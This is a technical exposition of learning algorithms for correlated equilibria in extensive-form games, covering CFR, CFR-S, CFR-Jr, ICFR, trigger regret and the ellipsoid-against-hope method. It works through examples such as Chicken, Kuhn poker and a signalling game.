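In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can drop the mediator. Let u be player 1's payoff and −u player 2's, let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of their own strategies in sequence form, and let ū be player 1's average payoff over the rounds. Since u is linear in each strategy, the two regret bounds become

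u(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε for every x

u(x̄, y) ≥ ū − ε for every y

Setting y = ȳ in the second line shows that x̄ earns at least ū − ε against ȳ. By the first line, no other strategy earns more than ū + ε, so player 1 can gain at most 2ε by switching. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so (x̄, ȳ) is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The averaging has to use the sequence form. Suppose a poker player always bets in one iteration and would fold to a raise, then never bets in the next but would call a raise if it did bet. The sequence-form average bets half the time and always folds to a raise, which matches how the player played. Averaging the local probabilities would make the player call half the raises.

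Practical solvers for zero-sum games usually update the players in turn, not simultaneously, and the proofs above do not automatically apply to them. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a version of regret matching plus that adds a prediction of the next regret performs best on most benchmarks, but has no general convergence guarantee under alternating updates. They proved that halving the prediction makes the averages converge in two-player zero-sum payoff tables, with an error proportional to 1/T.

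### Why separate averages fail in other games

The zero-sum proof needs player 2's low regret to give a lower bound on player 1's payoff. In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be the other's loss, so player 2's regret gives no such bound. Player 1 may earn much less against ȳ than it did during the rounds, because the average strategies do not preserve which strategies the players used together.

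The game of Chicken illustrates this loss. Suppose the drivers repeat the four rounds (C, C), (C, C), (C, D) and (D, C), so that their average joint play is the 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 equilibrium. Each earns 5.25 on average. Neither driver has any regret, because always yielding would have earned 5 and always daring 7·¾ = 5.25.

Taken separately, each driver yields with probability 3/4. If the drivers randomise independently with these probabilities, both dare in one play out of 16, and each earns

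6·(9/16) + 2·(3/16) + 7·(3/16) = 5.0625

But a driver who switches to D earns 5.25. The two averages therefore don't form a Nash equilibrium, and their product isn't even an NFCCE, since a driver could gain by deciding to switch before the game starts.

Cycling can also arise when players use a learning algorithm. Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games*, ran ordinary regret matching on a variation of Shapley's game, a cyclic game like rock-paper-scissors. The average joint play converged to a coarse equilibrium. But for the players' average strategies played independently, the most that a player could gain by deviating kept rising and falling without approaching zero.

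Sychrovský, Solinas and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning*, measured how close CFR's separate averages come to a Nash equilibrium in a family of such games. After 16,384 rounds, the averages were within 0.01 of one in 78% of the games, within 0.001 in 9%, and within 0.00001 in none. The version with regret matching plus, which is usually the better choice in zero-sum games, came within 0.01 in only 9%. They chose the family because regret minimisers do badly on it, so these rates are not typical. On many standard benchmarks, the separate averages end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

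### Keeping the correlation: CFR-S and CFR-Jr

A general-sum solver therefore has to keep a mixture of profiles, whereas a zero-sum solver keeps one average strategy per player. The direct way to do this is to save the profile from every round. Three-player Kuhn poker, a toy game in which each player holds one card, has 72 decision points with a six-rank deck. With two actions at each, that is 144 numbers per round, or 144 million after a million rounds.

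Celli and colleagues proposed two ways to build an explicit joint distribution over pure strategies. The first, CFR-S, draws one action at every information set from the current regret-matching probabilities. This gives each player a pure strategy for the round, and the players compute their regrets against the pure strategies the others drew. The algorithm counts how often each combination of pure strategies occurs. With probability one, these frequencies converge to the set of NFCCEs, but the sampling makes the process noisy.

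CFR-Jr avoids the noise by running ordinary CFR and splitting each player's strategy into a short list of weighted pure strategies. It starts with the probability that the player's own choices lead to each leaf. At each step, it picks the pure strategy whose reachable leaves have the largest minimum remaining probability, gives the strategy that minimum as its weight, and subtracts the weight from each of those leaves.

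The poker player from the earlier example bets half the time and calls a raise with probability 0.4. The algorithm assigns probability to the player's three pure strategies in turn: 0.5 to not betting, 0.3 to betting and then folding to a raise, and 0.2 to betting and then calling. These sum to 1, so no probability is left over.

Each step uses up at least one leaf, so the list is never longer than the number of leaves. Building it takes time proportional to at most the square of that number. CFR-Jr then multiplies the players' lists together and adds the result to a running sum. If every player's average regret is at most ε, the final distribution is an ε-NFCCE.

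The multiplication can take a lot of computation. If three players' strategies each split into 50 pure strategies, one round produces up to 125,000 joint plans. One referee noted in NeurIPS's published reviews (2019) that the paper bounds the running time of the splitting step but not of CFR-Jr as a whole.

Celli and colleagues tested both algorithms on Kuhn poker, the larger toy poker game Leduc, Goofspiel with four rules for tied bids (labelled A, DA, DH and AL), and random games. For a selection of these games, the table shows how long each algorithm took to bring the largest gain from deviating below 0.5% of the payoff range, and the welfare as a share of the best possible in any NFCCE. The poker games are zero-sum, so they have no welfare to compare.

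| Game | Decision points | CFR-S time | CFR-Jr time | CFR-S welfare | CFR-Jr welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 players, 6 ranks | 72 | 9 h 15 min | 13 s | – | – |
| Kuhn, 3 players, 10 ranks | 120 | over 24 h | 73 s | – | – |
| Leduc, 3 players, 6 ranks | 2,664 | over 24 h | 11 h 19 min | – | – |
| Goofspiel, 2 players, DA | 4,856 | 3 h 28 min | 56 min | 0.918 | 0.976 |
| Goofspiel, 3 players, DA | 98,508 | over 24 h | 1 h 50 min | 0.987 | 1.000 |
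| Goofspiel, 3 players, AL | 98,508 | 15 h 32 min | 5 h | 0.692 | 0.730 |
| Random, 3 players, depth 15 | 24,542 | 4 h 28 min | 15 min | 0.924 | 0.931 |

At this accuracy, CFR-Jr was faster in every game that either algorithm solved within a day. The sampling noise matters most at high accuracy. In the smallest Kuhn game, both algorithms needed between one and two seconds to reach 5%. Going from 5% to 0.5% took CFR-Jr about 13 times as long, and CFR-S more than 20,000 times as long.

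CFR-S sometimes reached a given accuracy sooner than CFR-Jr in Celli and colleagues' experiments, although they write that CFR-Jr "consistently outperforms" CFR-S. In four of the eight Goofspiel games, CFR-S reached an accuracy of 0.05% within 18 hours, while CFR-Jr did not reach it in 24. CFR-S also reached 5% sooner in some games. For example, it took 33 minutes in three-player Goofspiel with rule AL, while CFR-Jr took 81.

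Celli and colleagues also tested a column-generation solver designed to find optimal equilibria, which they changed to stop at the first equilibrium it found. It solved only the two smallest Kuhn games within a day, taking about 4 and 15 hours. In two-player Goofspiel with rule DA, ordinary CFR, with the players' average strategies multiplied together, did far worse than CFR-S and CFR-Jr in both accuracy and welfare.

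They also describe the welfare of CFR-Jr as always nearly optimal, but it was 73% of the best possible in the three-player Goofspiel game with rule AL, and about 90% and 93% in the random games. In the other seven Goofspiel games it was at least 97.6%. CFR-Jr does not optimise for welfare. It uses the same strategies as CFR, so in the signalling game it would also settle on a total payoff of 6, whereas an EFCE gives 10.

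### Disobeying after seeing the advice

An NFCCE, unlike an EFCE, need not deter a player from disobeying a recommendation after seeing it, as the game with the actions d, s and w showed.

*Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) gives an example in which the welfare of the best NFCCE can exceed that of the best EFCE by any amount. In the example, two players choose without seeing each other's move, and the game has a parameter k, which can be any number above 1.

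| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | k, 0 | −k², 0 | −k², 1 |
| a₂ | −k², 0 | 1, 0 | −k², −1 |

A mediator recommends (a₁, b₁) or (a₂, b₂) with equal probability. Player 2 earns 0 by obeying. Committing to b₃ in advance would earn 1 half the time and −1 the other half, which also averages 0, so the plan is an NFCCE with welfare (k + 1)/2.

But a player 2 who is told b₁ knows that player 1 has been told a₁, and can earn 1 by playing b₃. This happens half the time, so the EFCE gap is 1/2. To keep player 2 obedient after b₁, the mediator would have to recommend (a₂, b₁) at least as often as (a₁, b₁), and player 1 would lose k² each time. That loss exceeds the value of (a₁, b₁), so the best EFCE always recommends (a₂, b₂) and has welfare 1, however large k is.

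CFR might still reach an EFCE without a guarantee, but Morrill and colleagues found a game in which it doesn't. They extended Shapley's game so that player 1, after choosing rock, paper or scissors, privately predicts whether player 2 has chosen rock. A correct prediction of rock earns a bonus b, and a correct prediction that player 2 chose something else earns b/3.

The players in Shapley's game tend to fall into a cycle that avoids ties and uses the six other pairs of moves equally often. When player 1 chooses rock in this cycle, player 2 has always chosen something else, so player 1 should predict that. But the counterfactual value leaves out player 1's own probability of choosing rock, so the learner at this decision point gives rounds in which player 1 chose paper or scissors the same weight as rounds in which player 1 chose rock. Player 2 chooses rock in a third of all rounds, so predicting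 rock appears to be worth b/3 and predicting something else 2b/9. CFR therefore wrongly recommends predicting rock. A player who obeyed until reaching this point and then switched predictions would gain b/3 in a third of the plays.

In their simulations, the gain from the best such deviation stopped shrinking, whether the players updated together or in turn. Player 1 can profit from changing the recommended prediction without seeing it, so CFR found neither an EFCCE nor an EFCE. However, Morrill and colleagues proved that CFR rules out some deviations that an NFCCE allows, such as playing towards a chosen decision point whatever the mediator advises, taking a fixed action there, and obeying everywhere else.

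An early version of *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* by Celli, Farina and colleagues (2020) contained a mistaken proof that CFR-S converges to an EFCCE. The proof weights rounds incorrectly. It equates the regret at an information set, which adds up over every round, with the gain from deviating there, which arises only in rounds when the player's own plan leads to that set. To reach an EFCE, a learner must instead measure its regret separately for each trigger, counting only the rounds in which its plan leads to the trigger's information set and recommends the trigger's action.

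## How can players reach an EFCE by learning alone?

A learner that measures regret separately for each trigger has to keep all these regrets small with a single strategy, even though different triggers may require different changes to it.

Celli and colleagues (2020) gave the first algorithm with which players can reach an EFCE by learning independently in games with any number of players and with chance moves. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, rebuilt it on a more general method and proved a bound on how fast it converges. Each player needs to know their own payoffs and the strategies the others used in each round, but not the others' payoffs. Game theorists call such learners uncoupled.

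### Regret against a set of rules

Φ-regret measures how much more a player would have earned by applying one fixed rule to every strategy they played. A rule φ turns a strategy into another strategy, and Φ is the set of rules that count:

R = max over φ in Φ of Σₜ [u(φ(xᵗ), yᵗ) − u(xᵗ, yᵗ)]

Φ-regret is external regret when every rule in Φ returns a fixed strategy regardless of its input. For an EFCE, Φ has to contain the trigger deviations. If a pure strategy plays to I and chooses a there, the rule for the trigger (I,a) and continuation y replaces everything from I onwards with y. Otherwise, it leaves the strategy unchanged. The Φ-regret for this set of rules is the trigger regret.

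Trigger regret can be large when external regret is negative. Suppose the players in the game with actions d, s and w alternate between (s, w) and (w, s), as in that game's coarse equilibrium. Each player earns more than any fixed action would have earned, but would have earned 1 more in every second round by playing d whenever they would have played w. The average trigger regret is therefore 1/2, which a learner that tracks only external regret does not detect.

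Players also randomise, so the rules have to work on sequence-form strategies. A trigger rule takes away the probability of the trigger and of everything after it, then hands out the same amount as y prescribes:

φ(x)(s) = x(s)·[s is neither the trigger nor after it] + x(I,a)·y(s)·[s is at I or below]

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a player chooses a or b at decision A and, after b, may reach decision B and choose c or d. Let x be 0.25 for a, 0.75 for b, 0.5 for c and 0.25 for d. Suppose also that the trigger is b, and that the continuation plays a half the time and b followed by c the other half. The rule then splits the 0.75 equally between a and b followed by c, which gives 0.625 for a, 0.375 for b, 0.375 for c and 0 for d.

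Because the rule is linear in x, applying it to a randomised strategy gives the same result as applying it to each pure strategy in the mixture and averaging.

### Why small trigger regret gives an EFCE

After the players play T rounds, a mediator uses their average joint play as its plan. The mediator secretly draws a round t, as before, but now reveals the moves one at a time. Suppose player i follows this advice except for one trigger deviation, with trigger (I,a) and continuation y.

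If the plan that the mediator drew for player i does not lead to I and recommend a there, the trigger never goes off, and player i obeys throughout. The rule φ leaves such a plan alone. If the plan does contain the trigger, player i plays y from I onwards, which is what φ makes of the plan. The other players' plans stay the same in both cases. In a round t, deviating therefore earns player i the payoff u(φ(xᵢᵗ), x₋ᵢᵗ). Averaged over the mediator's draw, the gain from deviating is

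(1/T) Σₜ [u(φ(xᵢᵗ), x₋ᵢᵗ) − u(xᵢᵗ, x₋ᵢᵗ)]

The largest value of this expression over all triggers and continuations is player i's trigger regret divided by T. If every player's average trigger regret is at most ε, the average joint play is an ε-EFCE. Celli and colleagues proved that the EFCE gap equals the largest average trigger regret of any player.

The argument depends on the deviating player knowing that the mediator has recommended a at I, but not which round it drew. They must therefore use the same continuation y for every round that triggers the deviation. Trigger regret is also measured against one continuation for all those rounds.

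### Learning over rules and playing a fixed point

A player can't simply run a standard regret minimiser on strategies, because the benchmark changes with the strategies the player chooses. Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008), building on work by Hazan and Kale, found a general way around this. Their template runs a regret minimiser whose choices are rules. Each round has three steps:

1. The minimiser proposes a rule φᵗ, which may be a mixture of rules in Φ.
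2. The player finds a strategy xᵗ that the rule leaves unchanged, so that φᵗ(xᵗ) = xᵗ, and plays it.
3. The player sees the others' strategies and credits every rule φ with u(φ(xᵗ), yᵗ), the payoff it would have produced.

The minimiser's own external regret, measured over rules, is

max over φ of Σₜ [u(φ(xᵗ), yᵗ) − u(φᵗ(xᵗ), yᵗ)]

Since φᵗ(xᵗ) = xᵗ, the second term is the player's actual payoff, and the expression is exactly the player's Φ-regret. Any algorithm that keeps external regret small over the set of rules therefore keeps Φ-regret small over the strategies.

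The proposed rule describes how the player should change strategy, based on past rounds. A strategy that the rule leaves unchanged already incorporates that change.

To apply the template to trigger deviations, Farina and colleagues needed an efficient regret minimiser over trigger rules, of which there can be exponentially many. They also needed a fast way to find a fixed point of any mixture of such rules.

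### One learner for each trigger

Rules with the same trigger differ only in their continuation, which is a strategy for the part of the game from I onwards. CFR can learn such a strategy, so the algorithm runs a separate copy of CFR for every trigger, each covering the player's decisions from I onwards. A player with ten decisions between two actions needs 20 copies.

The copy for trigger (I,a) receives the same payoffs as ordinary CFR would, multiplied by xᵗ(I,a), the player's own probability of playing to I and choosing a. This factor removes the error that CFR made in the game with the prediction bonus. For example, the copy for the trigger "predict rock after choosing rock" gets no payoffs from rounds in which player 1 chose paper. In the remaining rounds, player 2 never chose rock, so the copy learns to predict something else.

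One more learner uses regret matching to set the weight λ(I,a) of each trigger (I,a). A trigger's reward is what the player would have earned by applying the rule that the trigger's copy proposed. The rule for the round is the average of all the trigger rules, weighted by λ(I,a). The player stores it as a list of the weights and the proposed continuations q(I,a), without ever writing it out as a matrix.

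Combining the learners adds little regret. Suppose the best rule in hindsight belongs to some trigger. The loss from using the weights instead of always using that trigger's copy is at most the regret of the weights, and the loss from using the copy instead of the best continuation is at most the copy's own regret. The total regret is therefore at most the regret of the weights plus the largest regret of any single copy, not the sum over all 20 copies.

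### Building the fixed point from the root down

Start with a player who has only decision A. Suppose that the rule moves 0.3 of a's probability to b and 0.1 of b's probability to a. A strategy stays unchanged if the two flows cancel:

0.3·x(a) = 0.1·x(b)

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the fixed point is (0.25, 0.75). It is also the stationary distribution of a two-state Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. This chain jumps from a to b with probability 0.3 and from b to a with probability 0.1, so in the long run it spends a quarter of its time in a.

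Now add decision B, which the player can reach only after b. The rule is a mixture over four triggers:

| Trigger | Weight | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | a with probability 1/4; b, then c, with probability 3/4 |
| b | 0.2 | a with probability 1/2; b, then c, with probability 1/2 |
| c | 0.2 | d |
| d | 0.2 | c |

At A, the first trigger moves 0.4·¾ = 0.3 of a's probability to b, and the second moves 0.2·½ = 0.1 of b's probability to a. The other two triggers don't affect A. The solution there is still (0.25, 0.75), and nothing further down can change it.

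The player therefore reaches B with probability 0.75. Trigger b removes 0.2 of the probability below b, which is 0.15. Triggers a and b also add probability at B, where both continuations choose c. Trigger a adds 0.3·0.25 = 0.075, and trigger b adds 0.1·0.75 = 0.075. The total added equals the total removed because the strategy is already a fixed point at A.

This makes another two-state chain. A fifth of c's probability leaves through trigger b and returns as c, and another fifth moves to d through trigger c. A fifth of d's probability moves to c through trigger b, and another fifth does so through trigger d. The chain therefore moves from c to d with probability 0.2 and from d to c with probability 0.4. It balances when c is twice as likely as d, so the 0.75 splits into 0.5 for c and 0.25 for d.

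Applying the whole rule confirms the result, since the new value for c is 0.6·0.5 + 0.15 + 0.2·0.25 = 0.5 and the new value for d is 0.6·0.25 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.25.

The general procedure visits the player's information sets from the root downwards. At each one, it adds up the contributions from triggers higher in the tree, builds a transition matrix with one row and one column per action, and finds a stationary distribution. It then multiplies that distribution by the player's probability of playing to that information set. If this probability is zero, so are all the strategy's entries there. The procedure never solves a system larger than the number of actions at one information set.

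### A run on the signalling game

The algorithm is short enough to follow by hand in the signalling game of von Stengel and Forges. Suppose the players use their randomised strategies directly, without sampling actions from them.

All weights and continuations start uniform, so round 1 goes as it did for CFR, and r is worth more to the receiver than l after either signal. Moving probability from l to r would have helped the receiver, and moving it from r to l would have hurt. The weights therefore move to the two triggers for l, with 1/2 on each, and the copies of CFR for those triggers now propose r.

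The rule for round 2 moves half of l's probability to r after each signal, and none of r's probability to l. It leaves only one strategy unchanged, which is always answering r. The sender earns the same from both signals in every round, so it has no regrets and keeps choosing at random, and the receiver has no reason to change again.

The largest trigger regret stays at 0.25 after round 1, when the receiver played l with probability 1/2 and would have gained 0.5 by playing r instead. The EFCE gap after T rounds is therefore 0.25/T.

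### The guarantee and what a round costs

Let |Σ| be the number of a player's sequences, including the empty sequence, and let D be the range of the payoffs. Farina and colleagues proved that the player's trigger regret after T rounds is at most 2D|Σ|√T, whatever the other players do. The EFCE gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

The bound is loose. In the signalling game, where |Σ| is 5 for each player and payoffs range from 0 to 10, it guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after a million rounds, but the run above reaches that gap in three rounds. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) improves the guaranteed rate to T^(−3/4).

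One round takes time proportional to |Σ|², plus the time to compute the stationary distributions. Ordinary CFR, once it has the payoffs, updates its strategy in time proportional to only |Σ|. In a three-player Leduc game where |Σ| is 7,687 for each player, |Σ|² is about 59 million per player.

The mediator needs the plan as a mixture of pure strategies. Farina and colleagues have each player draw one in every round. Starting at the top, the player chooses action a at I with probability x(I,a) divided by the probability of the last move before I, then does the same at the decisions that can follow. The others compute their payoffs against the strategy that the player drew. The draws are right on average, but they add noise. For n players and a game tree with |H| nodes, the average joint play is then an EFCE up to an error of

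D·(2|H| + √(8 log(n/δ))) / √T

with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability one, the play converges to the set of EFCEs in the limit.

The proof in the 2021 paper skips a step. It applies a bound on random errors to the best deviation, although which deviation is best depends on the random draws. Bounding the errors for all deviations at once fixes this, since there are finitely many. This adds another term that shrinks like 1/√T, so the rate is unchanged but the constant is larger.

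Sampling also saves memory. In the three-player Kuhn game with 72 two-way decisions, storing the pure strategies from one round takes at most 72 bits instead of 144 numbers, so a million rounds fit in 9 megabytes. A solver that uses the randomised strategies needs far more storage, but its regrets have no sampling noise.

The journal version (2022) claims its result only for learners with full-information feedback, who can work out after each round what every action would have earned, even at decision points that the play did not reach. A program that runs all the players has this information, but people who see only how their own games ended do not. The result therefore does not show that such people would reach an EFCE through experience.

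### ICFR, the earlier version

The algorithm in the 2020 paper, internal counterfactual regret minimisation (ICFR), draws one action at each information set, from the root downwards, without using a fixed point for the whole strategy. It keeps several small learners at every set. One minimises internal regret, which measures how much a player would have gained by replacing one particular action with another whenever they chose it. The others minimise external regret, with one for each earlier action of the player that leads away from the set.

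The player with decisions A and B has an internal learner at each decision and an external learner at B. If the plan chooses b at A, the internal learner at B picks the action there. If the plan chooses a, the player cannot reach B by obeying, but the external learner still picks an action there.

That action matters because a player who disobeys the recommendation a may play b and reach B. The regret for trigger a therefore has a part at A and a part at B. The external learner controls the part at B, which counts only the rounds in which the plan chose a. When the average joint play becomes a mediator's plan, the mediator can delete these extra entries because an obedient player never sees them.

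This example has six regrets to control, those of triggers a and b at A and those of all four triggers at B. In rounds with b, the internal learner at B controls the regrets for c and d. The regret for trigger b at B is at most the sum of these two, so it needs no separate learner. In each round, the only learner at each information set that receives nonzero payoffs is the one whose choice the player followed, so the other learners' regrets do not change.

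Celli and colleagues proved that ICFR converges to an EFCE with probability one, but gave no rate. In their experiments, they implemented the internal learners with Blum and Mansour's algorithm, which runs one external learner per action and plays the stationary distribution of the matrix formed by those learners' strategies. This version therefore still uses a Markov chain, inside each information set.

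### Measuring the EFCE gap

Since the gap equals the largest average trigger regret, a solver can compute it exactly instead of relying on the bound. For each trigger (I,a), it keeps a running total for every move s of the player at I or below:

g(s) = Σₜ xᵗ(I,a)·ℓᵗ(s)

Here ℓᵗ(s) adds up the player's payoffs at the leaves where s is the player's last move, each weighted by the probability that chance and the other players play towards the leaf in round t. The best continuation then comes from a single pass upwards from the leaves. At each information set I′ on the way, the solver computes

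V(I′) = max over a′ of [g(I′,a′) + Σ V(I″)]

where the sum covers the player's information sets I″ that can come next after a′. V(I)/T is what the player would earn by disobeying at the trigger in the best way. The solver subtracts what obeying earns after the trigger, and the largest difference over all triggers and players is the EFCE gap. One traversal of the tree can handle every trigger, if each information set carries one value V for each trigger at or above it.

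Suppose the players of the signalling game play each of the four plans behind the coin-flipping equilibrium once. In two of the rounds, the plan has the bad sender send X. In one of these, the good sender also sends X, so the receiver answers l after X and r after Y. In the other, the good sender sends Y, and the receiver does the reverse. The bad type comes up half the time, so g is 6·½ = 3 for X, from the first of these two rounds, and 3 for Y, from the second. Obeying earned 3 in total, so this trigger has no regret.

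The same calculation for a receiver who sees X and hears l gives 10 for l and 9 for r over the rounds in which the trigger is activated. No other trigger gains anything either, so the gap is zero.

### Experiments

Celli and colleagues tested ICFR on seven games, whose sizes are in the table. They ran 10,000 rounds with 50 random seeds and measured the EFCE gap of the average joint play.

| Game | Players | Decision points per player | Sequence-form entries per player |
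|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 3 ranks | 3 | 12 | 25 |
| Kuhn poker, 4 ranks | 3 | 16 | 33 |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 2 | 213 | 262 |
| Goofspiel, 4 ranks | 2 | 8,716 | 10,649 |
| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 3 | 837 | 934 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 3 | 3,294 | 7,687 |
| Battleship, 2×2 grid, 3 shots | 2 | 1,413 and 1,873 | 2,965 and 4,101 |

They plot the gaps but don't tabulate the final values. They describe the gap as falling roughly in proportion to 1/T, faster than the 1/√T that the theory guarantees. Battleship converged noticeably more slowly than the other games, and they suggest that equilibria that mix many pure strategies are harder to compute. Seven small games over 10,000 rounds are limited evidence for a general rate.

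In all the games, the gains from the deviations that define an EFCCE and an NFCCE shrank at a similar rate. ICFR was the first algorithm to compute approximate EFCCEs efficiently in general-sum games with more than two players and chance moves. The previous method handled only two-player games without chance moves.

Celli and colleagues also report that ICFR found an NFCCE of accuracy 0.1 in about nine hours on the three-player Leduc game, which has almost 10,000 decision points in total. They write that their earlier algorithms, CFR-S and CFR-Jr, could not reach that accuracy within 24 hours on a Leduc game with 1,200 decision points and at most one bet per round. That is hard to reconcile with their 2019 results, in which CFR-Jr solved a Leduc game with 2,664 decision points to 0.5% of the payoff range in 11 hours and 19 minutes. If players of that game could bet once per round, at the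 usual 2 and 4 chips, a player could lose 7 chips or win 14, so 0.5% of the 21-chip range would be about 0.1, the same accuracy. The size of ICFR's advantage is therefore uncertain.

The 2021 paper adds no experiments, so these results don't directly measure how the version with one fixed point for the whole strategy performs.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

The run on the signalling game ended with payoffs of (0, 6), the same as with ordinary CFR, although both players earn more in the coin-flipping equilibrium. Trigger regret measures only what a player could gain by deviating alone, which is nothing for either player under the plan in which the receiver always answers r. Uncoupled learners also don't know the others' payoffs, so they cannot aim for high welfare.

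Different runs can end in different equilibria. Celli and colleagues ran ICFR with 100 random seeds on a two-player Goofspiel game with a fixed order of prizes, and plotted the players' payoffs inside the sets of possible EFCE, EFCCE and NFCCE payoffs. They describe the welfare as "not too far" from the best possible, but give no figures. A solver can run many seeds and keep the best result, but it can only choose among the equilibria that the learners reach. Without sampling, the runs have no randomness, so every run on the signalling game from the uniform start ends at (0, 6).

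## How quickly and how exactly can an EFCE be reached?

Players who minimise trigger regret approach an EFCE but in general never reach one exactly. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, each extra decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. An older method computes an exact EFCE in polynomial time, but it needs so many steps that researchers turned to learning methods and then looked for ways to speed those up.

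### Ellipsoid against hope

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden published the method in 2008 for one-shot games with many players. It builds on Hart and Schmeidler's 1989 proof that correlated equilibria exist. The proof uses a zero-sum game between a correlator, who picks a distribution over joint plans, and a deviator, who picks a rule for each player. The deviator earns the total that the players would gain by applying their rules to the recommendations. If a distribution keeps this total at or below zero for every choice of rules, it is a correlated equilibrium.

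If the correlator knows each player's deviation rule, it can have each player independently play a strategy that their own rule leaves unchanged, so nobody gains by deviating. Since the correlator can do this for every choice of rules, the minimax theorem implies that there is a single distribution under which no player gains from any rule.

In Chicken, suppose the deviator gives both drivers a rule that moves 0.3 of the probability on C (yield) to D (dare) and 0.1 of the probability on D to C. The rule leaves the strategy that yields with probability 1/4 unchanged. By following the rule, the drivers gain 0.6 in total when both yield and 0.4 when both dare, but lose 0.7 when one yields and the other dares. If both play this strategy independently, their average total gain is 0.6·(1/16) + 0.4·(9/16) − 0.7·(6/16) = 0.

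A linear program for the single distribution would need one variable for every joint plan, and two players with ten two-way decisions each have over a million joint plans. The method therefore uses variables that describe only the deviator's rules. It looks for rules, scaled up by any factor, that gain at least 1 against every joint plan. It is called "ellipsoid against hope" because no such rules exist.

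1. The ellipsoid method keeps a region that would contain any solution, and proposes the rules at its centre.
2. The correlator replies with a distribution against which those rules gain nothing.
3. This reply violates the requirement of gaining at least 1, so the method cuts away the half of the region on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.
4. When the region is too small to hold a solution, the method stops.
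5. A second linear program finds weights for mixing the replies collected on the way.

The last step works because the method would have made the same cuts if those replies had been the correlator's only options. The deviator therefore can't beat every mixture of them, so some mixture is an equilibrium. The linear program has no objective, so the equilibrium it finds need not be a good one.

The number of steps is polynomial because each cut shrinks the volume by at least a fixed factor. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, bound it for one-shot games by

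5N·(5N⁴ + 7N⁵)·ln u

where u is the largest payoff and N adds up the squares of the players' numbers of actions. For Chicken, N is 8 and u is 7, so the bound is about 19 million steps for a game with four outcomes. Jiang and Leyton-Brown note that better estimates would lower it, but the method can't stop early by finding a solution, because there is none to find.

The original version can also fail to return an exact equilibrium, as Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar showed in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010). Their example is a symmetric game with three players and two actions each. The algorithm outputs a mixture of symmetric product distributions with rational probabilities, but the game's only equilibrium that mixes such distributions has irrational probabilities. The three researchers later withdrew the paper, but Jiang and Leyton-Brown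 believe its results are correct, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the flaw.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown's repair replaces each reply with a single joint plan. Starting from the independent strategies, the algorithm fixes one player's action at a time, choosing an action that keeps the deviator's expected gain at zero or below. In the Chicken example, it can fix C for the row player, which lowers the expected gain to −0.375, and then must fix D for the column player. Because each reply is a single joint plan, each cut is one of the original constraints, which avoids the precision problem. The final equilibrium mixes a polynomial number of joint plans.

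The original method requires the number of pure strategies to be polynomial in the size of the game, which does not generally hold in game trees. *Computing an Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium in Polynomial Time* (Huang and von Stengel, 2008) avoids this requirement by using the structure of trigger deviations. Its algorithm has the same precision flaw as the original method, and Jiang and Leyton-Brown's repair fixes it here too.

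*Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact $\Phi$-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) gives a simpler version in which the correlator's reply is the same fixed point that a learner would play. This version needs O(N⁷φ) replies, where N is now the number of entries needed to store the rules and φ is the number of bits in a constraint. In the signalling game of von Stengel and Forges, the two players' rules are each a 5×5 matrix, so N is 51 including one extra entry, and N⁷ is about 900 billion. This is a worst-case bound, but it is consistent with reports that these methods scale poorly to large games.

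The ellipsoid approach has the advantage at extreme precision. *Learning and Computation of $\Phi$-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) gives a general version whose running time is polynomial in log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles that logarithm, whereas a learner whose error shrinks as 1/√T needs 10,000 times as many rounds.

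### Predicting the next payoff

Ordinary regret minimisers react to the payoffs of past rounds. An optimistic learner also guesses the payoffs of the next round and adds them to its totals in advance. The usual guess is that the next round will resemble the last one, which therefore counts twice. At a single decision, optimistic multiplicative weights chooses each action with probability proportional to

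exp(η·(total payoff so far + payoff in the last round))

where the learning rate η controls how fast the player reacts. Leaving out factors for the size of the game, the regret of such a learner is at most about

1/η + η·Σₜ (change in payoffs between rounds t − 1 and t)²

If the other players keep changing their strategies abruptly, the sum grows like T, so the best choice is η = 1/√T and the regret is √T, as before. But if every player learns with a small η, their strategies and payoffs change by about η per round. The sum is then about Tη², and the bound becomes 1/η + Tη³. With η = T^(−1/4), both terms equal T^(1/4), so the average regret falls like T^(−3/4). Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues proved this rate for EFCE in *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria*.

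The main difficulty was that a player who minimises trigger regret plays a fixed point of the proposed rule, and a fixed point can jump when the rule barely changes. Suppose a rule moves 0.001 of action a's probability to action b and 0.001 of b's to a. The fixed point plays each action with probability 1/2. If the rule instead moves 0.003 of a's probability to b, the probability of a drops to 1/4. The other players then see very different payoffs, and their predictions are wrong.

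The jump doesn't happen if every entry of the rule changes by only a small percentage. If the first number rises by 1% and the second falls by 1%, the probability of a goes from 0.5 to 0.495. Multiplicative weights makes only small percentage changes when η is small, because each update multiplies the probabilities by factors close to 1. Regret matching can make much larger changes, as in the earlier run on Chicken, where it took a driver's probability of yielding from 1 to 1/4 in a single round.

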